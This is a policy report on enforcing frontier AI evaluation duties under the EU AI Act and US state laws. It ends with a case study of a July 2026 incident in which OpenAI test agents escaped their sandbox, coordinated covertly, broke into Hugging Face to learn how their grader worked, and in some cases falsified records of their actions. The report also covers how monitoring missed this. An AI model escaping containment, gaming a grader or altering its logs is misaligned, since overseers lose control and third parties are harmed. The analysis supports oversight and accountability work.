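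The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control who shares its secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a written access agreement that lists what staff may discuss with evaluators and protects anyone who stays within it. Someone outside the company could review each case before the company disciplines an employee for going beyond the agreement.

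## Enforcing the duties

An independent evaluator can discover that a developer misreported its tests, but can't make the company correct the report, repair the model or pay a fine. That takes an authority with legal powers, enough staff to find breaches, and penalties that matter to companies earning billions of dollars a quarter.

### The ladder of powers

An authority normally starts with the mildest power that could settle the matter. It requests information, and if the answers leave doubts, it orders a test of the model. If the result is bad, it can order a repair, and if that isn't enough, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines punish breaches, including a refusal to cooperate at an earlier step. An authority that can't impose a penalty itself has to sue for one.

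The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models directly, without suing them. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026 and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, including one with no sales. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum for a developer that withholds documents or access to its model, so a company can't avoid a large fine by refusing to cooperate and accepting a smaller one.

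In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to go to court to enforce these duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. New York's act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

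| Power | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Commission, under Article 91 | Attorney general, through ordinary investigative powers |
| Order a test | Commission, under Article 92 | No agency, though Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Order a repair | Commission, under Article 93 | A court, if the attorney general sues and the law allows it |
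| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission, under Article 93 | A court, on the same conditions |
| Fine | Commission, under Article 101 | A court, when the attorney general sues |

The state acts mainly require disclosure, so they give an attorney general who thinks a model is dangerous little to enforce if the developer's paperwork is in order. The Commission can act on the danger itself, but it can order new safeguards only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

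### From a first request to a fine

Take the developer that promised to delay any model that solved more than 50 of 200 cyber tasks, then reported that its new model solved 40. Suppose a company that builds products on the model repeats the tasks and finds that the model solves 80. The company can complain to the Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An employee of the developer could instead use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the AI Act's scientific panel can send a formal alert.

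The Commission would probably begin by asking for the test records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline. A false or misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine, so the developer has good reason to correct its figure now.

If the records don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects the developer of breaking a rule. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

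Suppose the evaluation confirms that the model solves 80 tasks, and the developer offers to limit advanced cyber work to approved customers. The European Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action, which is usually the quickest way to reduce the danger. Its implementing regulation lets it reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks the commitment, if the decision to close them relied on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

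In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. A frontier model may be its developer's best for only a few months, so a regulator without this power could easily finish its case after the model had been replaced.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Three weeks is short for a dispute about elicitation or the scoring of 200 tasks, but the developer can ask for more time.

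The developer can also see the evidence against it. The Commission must give it every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they can't be employees of the developer and can't pass on what they read. These restrictions protect rivals and customers whose documents are in the file, but they also mean that the engineers who ran the disputed tests may have to rely on an outsider to find any flaw in a competitor's evidence.

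The Commission can fine the developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to fine a developer after a breach ends, and it can extend that period. If the developer made its false report on 1 March 2027 and the breach ended that day, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. A request for documents on 1 March 2031 would restart the five years and move the deadline to 1 March 2036. Further requests could not extend it past 1 March 2037, not counting time spent in court. Developers therefore need to keep the records behind a release decision for about ten years, far longer than they would for monitoring alone.

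### What authorities have enforced so far

Before August 2026 the AI Office could ask for information but couldn't punish a refusal. It held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In March, an official said that some smaller developers were forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

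The office sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives the exact day as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had already sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some reports give the date of that announcement as the date of the requests.

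Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of use. It did not send the safety questions to some of these developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Mätzler notes that each document was titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

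On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming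 harder to monitor.

The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. If the Commission pursues the cases, it will have to establish how far its powers extend inside a laboratory.

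Three European campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to use every available power, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' statements about computing power and test results, Uuk reports. Checking these statements is the more useful demand for now, since the Commission can't otherwise judge the replies it has received.

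American authorities have relied on courts and older laws. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its agents' July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The claim is unproven, but the case could establish what counts as adequate care sooner than a new law would.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could cover a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't apply. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can issue an order and seek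 penalties if the company violates it. This approach needs no new AI law, but it is less effective against developers that promise little.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and would take in $68 billion in a year. Three percent of that annual figure is $2.04 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

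The gain from a breach depends on what the company avoids. It might save $500,000 by skipping an outside evaluation, or gain sales by releasing a model that it should have held back. If the new model would raise revenue by 5%, a one-month delay costs about $283 million in sales and a six-month delay $1.7 billion. The table shows how likely detection has to be before each penalty deters the breach.

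| Breach | Gain | With a $1 million penalty | With a $2.04 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip an outside evaluation | $500,000 | More than 50% | More than 0.02% |
| Avoid a one-month delay | $283 million | No chance is high enough | More than 14% |
| Avoid a six-month delay | $1.7 billion | No chance is high enough | More than 83% |

A $1 million penalty is reasonable for a duty to publish a document, since complying costs little, but it is far too small to make a company delay a valuable model. An attorney general can count several violations, but it would take more than 283 for the penalties to exceed the cost of a one-month delay.

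The EU fine is a much stronger deterrent in theory, but $2.04 billion is the maximum. A fine of a tenth of that, $204 million, would be smaller than the gain from avoiding a one-month delay, even if detection were certain. The law also bases the maximum on turnover in the financial year before the decision, which favours companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million.

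Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the 3% ceiling with 4% under the EU's data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Raising the ceiling to 6% would halve the detection rates in the last column. Basing it on revenue from the latest four quarters would help more with the fastest-growing developers.

Losing access to a market could cost more than any of these fines. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, losing that market for eight weeks would cost about as much as the $2.04 billion fine. The Commission can lift a restriction once the developer repairs the fault, which gives the developer a reason to act quickly. But a restriction hurts customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that uses the model to repair its software, so the Commission may hesitate to impose one.

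These figures leave out damage to a company's reputation, which adds to the penalty, and they count sales instead of profit, which overstates the gain. But a company that fears losing its lead to a rival may value an extra month at more than a month's sales.

The chance of detection is harder to estimate than the fine. Before the Commission's powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Based on the estimate derived from METR's work at Anthropic, evaluating five large developers three times a year would take about 35 full-time people. That would occupy almost all of the office's safety staff, leaving hardly anyone to read incident reports or prepare cases. The office can hire outside experts, but its staff would have to supervise them.

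### How New York City's audit law failed

New York City has tried a compulsory audit with very little detection of violations. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

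The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and in two years it received two. The low number is unsurprising, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, and employers that ignore the law don't disclose it. Complaints were also hard to file. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line never reached the department.

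The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The main problem is detection, not the size of the fines. After a first violation, an employer can owe up to $1,500 for each day it uses the tool unlawfully, or about $550,000 a year, which is enough to worry most employers. But if all 17 cases were real, the department's review detected about 6% of them. At that rate, if the department reviewed one covered employer in ten each year, an employer that broke the law would have about a 0.6% chance of being caught. Its expected fine would be about $3,200 a year, which is probably less than the cost of an audit.

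Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost to $6,400. With the fine unchanged, reviewing every covered employer and catching half the violations would raise it to about $274,000. The city could start with a public register in which every large employer declares whether it uses such tools. Missing declarations would be visible, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than an employer's undisclosed decision that the law doesn't apply to it.

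Frontier developers are much easier to supervise in one respect, because there are so few of them. A regulator can identify every company and ask each for its reports on a fixed date. But a false test result is harder to notice than a missing audit, and a state attorney general with no technical staff could do little more than confirm that the documents exist.

### Liability and procurement

Courts can also make developers pay for harm. If a gang uses a model to attack a hospital and patients die, the patients' families might sue the developer for negligence. They don't have to wait for a regulator to act, and the damages can exceed any state penalty. But they would have to show that the model made a difference and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attack. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

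The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and injured people don't have to prove negligence. A court can presume that the product was defective if the maker withholds evidence or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer that skips an evaluation could therefore face damages as well as a fine. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would help the patients but not the hospital.

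Liability deters poorly when the damage could exceed the company's assets. A start-up with $50 million that risks causing $1 billion in damage can lose at most 5% of what it might destroy. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see the test results before setting a price. Compensation comes too late for harms that could kill thousands of people, so a regulator should try to prevent them.

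Governments can also enforce evaluation duties as customers. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model without an independent evaluation of the version it will use. It can write this condition into a contract without waiting for a new law, and end the contract if the developer breaks it. The condition would not affect people who download open weights or companies that don't sell to governments. Purchasing rules can also serve aims other than safety. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump has directed federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models. Buyers should publish the tests they require, so that developers and the public can see whether the purpose is safety.

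### Federal bills and state laws

Congress has several proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act with its independent audits, but has not passed a law on frontier evaluation. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills reports that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

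A daily penalty suits a continuing breach because it grows until the company complies. A 30-day violation would cost up to $7.5 million, more than California's maximum but less than 3% of the $283 million in the earlier example. A year-long violation would cost about $91 million. Unless the bill ties the penalty to revenue, it would give regulators more power over small developers than over the companies with the most capable models.

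The most disputed proposal is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate deployment and use. Trump pursued a similar aim in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order.

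Supporters of pre-emption want a single standard, as OpenAI does, and fifty sets of tests would use up scarce evaluators without a matching gain in safety. States passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before, but most of these concern particular uses, such as deepfakes and hiring, which the House draft would mostly leave to the states. The draft therefore seems likely to displace only a few laws, rather than much of the states' activity, as Mills expects. Those few include the most important ones for frontier safety, such as California's SB 53, while New York City's hiring law would probably survive.

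At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would rise by 42 points in three years, about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, developers would have no binding American duty to test or report on models throughout that time.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes pre-emption without federal duties less likely. A federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A workable compromise would let federal law replace a state duty only where a federal duty covers the same subject, and only once a federal agency can enforce that duty. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard, as they already do with some federal consumer laws. Developers would then have one set of tests,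 and states could still bring cases if the federal agency lost its staff or its interest in the subject.

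## Applying the regime to the OpenAI break-in of July 2026

One failure is publicly documented in enough detail to check each part of an evaluation regime against it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the ExploitGym benchmark. Agents taking the test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect its products, as is normal in capability tests, so safety depended on the test facility and the people watching it.

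### Who knew what, and when

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet against the rules | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
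| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out | Hugging Face, which can't tell whose agents they are |
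| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and the police |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in partly by luck. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

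### What METR found

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

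The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. They could produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automatic grader to read their records and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

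The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information, though METR says it knows of no important removals beyond those it marked. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and estimated that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check.

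METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR took no payment but used free access worth about $400,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that its summaries were misleading.

The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage went, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned its repairs, so METR in effect investigated the agents but not the company. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* suggested that lawmakers consider compulsory access once an incident passes a set severity, like the access the US National Transportation Safety Board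 has. A legal right of access would be better here, as it would for METR's work at Anthropic.

### The regime, part by part

| Part | Did it apply? | What it could have shown | How early, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of unreleased models | Lawyers dispute it in the EU; California requires only confidential summaries of risk from internal use | That OpenAI was running a very persistent model with few safeguards | Weeks before, to a regulator |
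| Red-teaming | OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents still got out | Some of the ways out | Before the test, to OpenAI |
| Capability tests | Yes, the test was one | That the models could take over internal systems | By late June, to OpenAI |
| Behaviour tests | OpenAI built the most relevant one afterwards | That agents break rules when a task is impossible | Before the test, to OpenAI |
| Impact assessment | No; the legal duties concern systems in use | Which outsiders an escape could harm | Before the test, to whoever approved it |
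| Decision to run the test | Yes, on 7 July | That nobody had fully explained the agents' earlier conduct | Four days before the break-in, to OpenAI's managers |
| Live monitoring | Partly; security alerts worked, but nothing monitored the agents' reasoning | Forbidden internet access | Up to three days before, to on-call staff |
| Outside verification | Only from 29 July | Unheeded warnings, if evaluators had had access in June | Weeks before, to evaluators |
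| Incident reporting | Yes, after the harm | Whose agents had attacked Hugging Face | From 20 July, to Hugging Face and the authorities |

Most of the evidence that could have prevented the break-in would have gone only to OpenAI. The decision to restart and the monitoring came closest to stopping it.

### What OpenAI could have known on 7 July

The warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight, though California claims in its lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable. Nobody could have known about the software flaws that the agents used after the restart, because they were new even to the supplier. According to OpenAI, there was also no known precedent for hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack.

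The 27 June decision is also more defensible than it looks, because a hacking test produces suspicious activity by design and most security alarms are false.

By 7 July, however, OpenAI had evidence that agents had exchanged messages, reached the internet and taken administrator control of an internal service. ExploitGym's designers had warned that many of its 898 tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. But different people knew these facts. The responders in June had recognised the message board, while the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have made it respond sooner.

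The restart is therefore the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI had blocked the route it knew about without finding out what the agents were trying to do. A simple rule would have helped, even if nobody had predicted the attack. If agents break out of their limits, the test stays stopped until someone can explain why they did and a person outside the test team approves a restart. A delay of a week or two would have done little harm compared with what followed.

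### Why an earlier behaviour test might have missed it

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A behaviour test that gives an agent an impossible task and checks whether it stops would probably have revealed some of this persistence.

The number of agents makes rare behaviour harder to rule out. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a behaviour test with 300 runs would have only a 3% chance of detecting this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and among 20,000 the chance that at least one would start a board is about 86%. Once the board existed, other agents didn't need to have the idea themselves. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined the attack.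 Some agents refused, and others took part after noting that the attack was outside their task. Testing agents one at a time would not measure how they influence each other, so developers also need to test groups.

The configuration in which a model is tested matters too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test built after the incident, attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A good result in that configuration would therefore have been little evidence about how the agents in the laboratory would behave.

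### Making the test itself safe

The evaluation itself caused the harm. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more incidents like this one unless it also sets safety standards for the facilities that run the tests.

The first requirement is isolation. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach a shared internal service that did. OpenAI now blocks both direct and indirect internet access in high-risk tests, and uses separate layers of protection so that a single failure doesn't let an agent escape. Test designers can also reduce the pressure to escape by removing broken tasks, letting agents report that a task is impossible, and limiting how many agents run at once and for how long. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

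Someone also has to supervise the test while it runs. OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning, but did not use them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring during the investigation, knowing what the agents had done. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Supervisors should also watch agents' actions, since models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. They also need records that agents can't alter. METR found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though these falsifications were only small, obvious trials.

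Supervisors need the power to stop a test quickly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Counted from the break-in, an hour would have been too long, because agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. But the agents had reached the internet three days earlier, and an hour from that point would have been soon enough. Stopping the test automatically at that point would be better still, since a false alarm would only mean repeating the test. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

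Outsiders harmed by a test need a way to find out who ran it. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies didn't connect their investigations until 20 July. A government office could keep a confidential list of high-risk cyber tests, with each developer's network addresses and a contact who answers at any hour. A victim could then ask the office to check its evidence against the list.

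Victims also need tools to investigate attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and it advises other defenders to have one ready. It doesn't want developers to abandon safeguards. Developers could instead approve incident responders for access in advance.

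### Telling the authorities

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day, so the Commission could have had at most about a day's notice of OpenAI's role.

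Other incidents took longer to emerge. In May or June, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and made more than 18,000 posts there, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged this only in September, after reportedly knowing for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company has since filed a report with the Commission, but a spokesman would not say when. The spokesman added that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another incident that OpenAI had not formally reported, and notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging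 Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Uuk reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen expects more incidents like this one and is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Hugging Face's chief executive has asked for much greater openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. METR wants companies to log all such misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

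METR's proposal matters most for incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. The most useful report OpenAI could have made concerned its staff's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. No outsider had reported any damage, so a duty that depends on serious harm would probably not have applied. A regulator that received a short notice that day could have asked, before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, why the agents had taken control.
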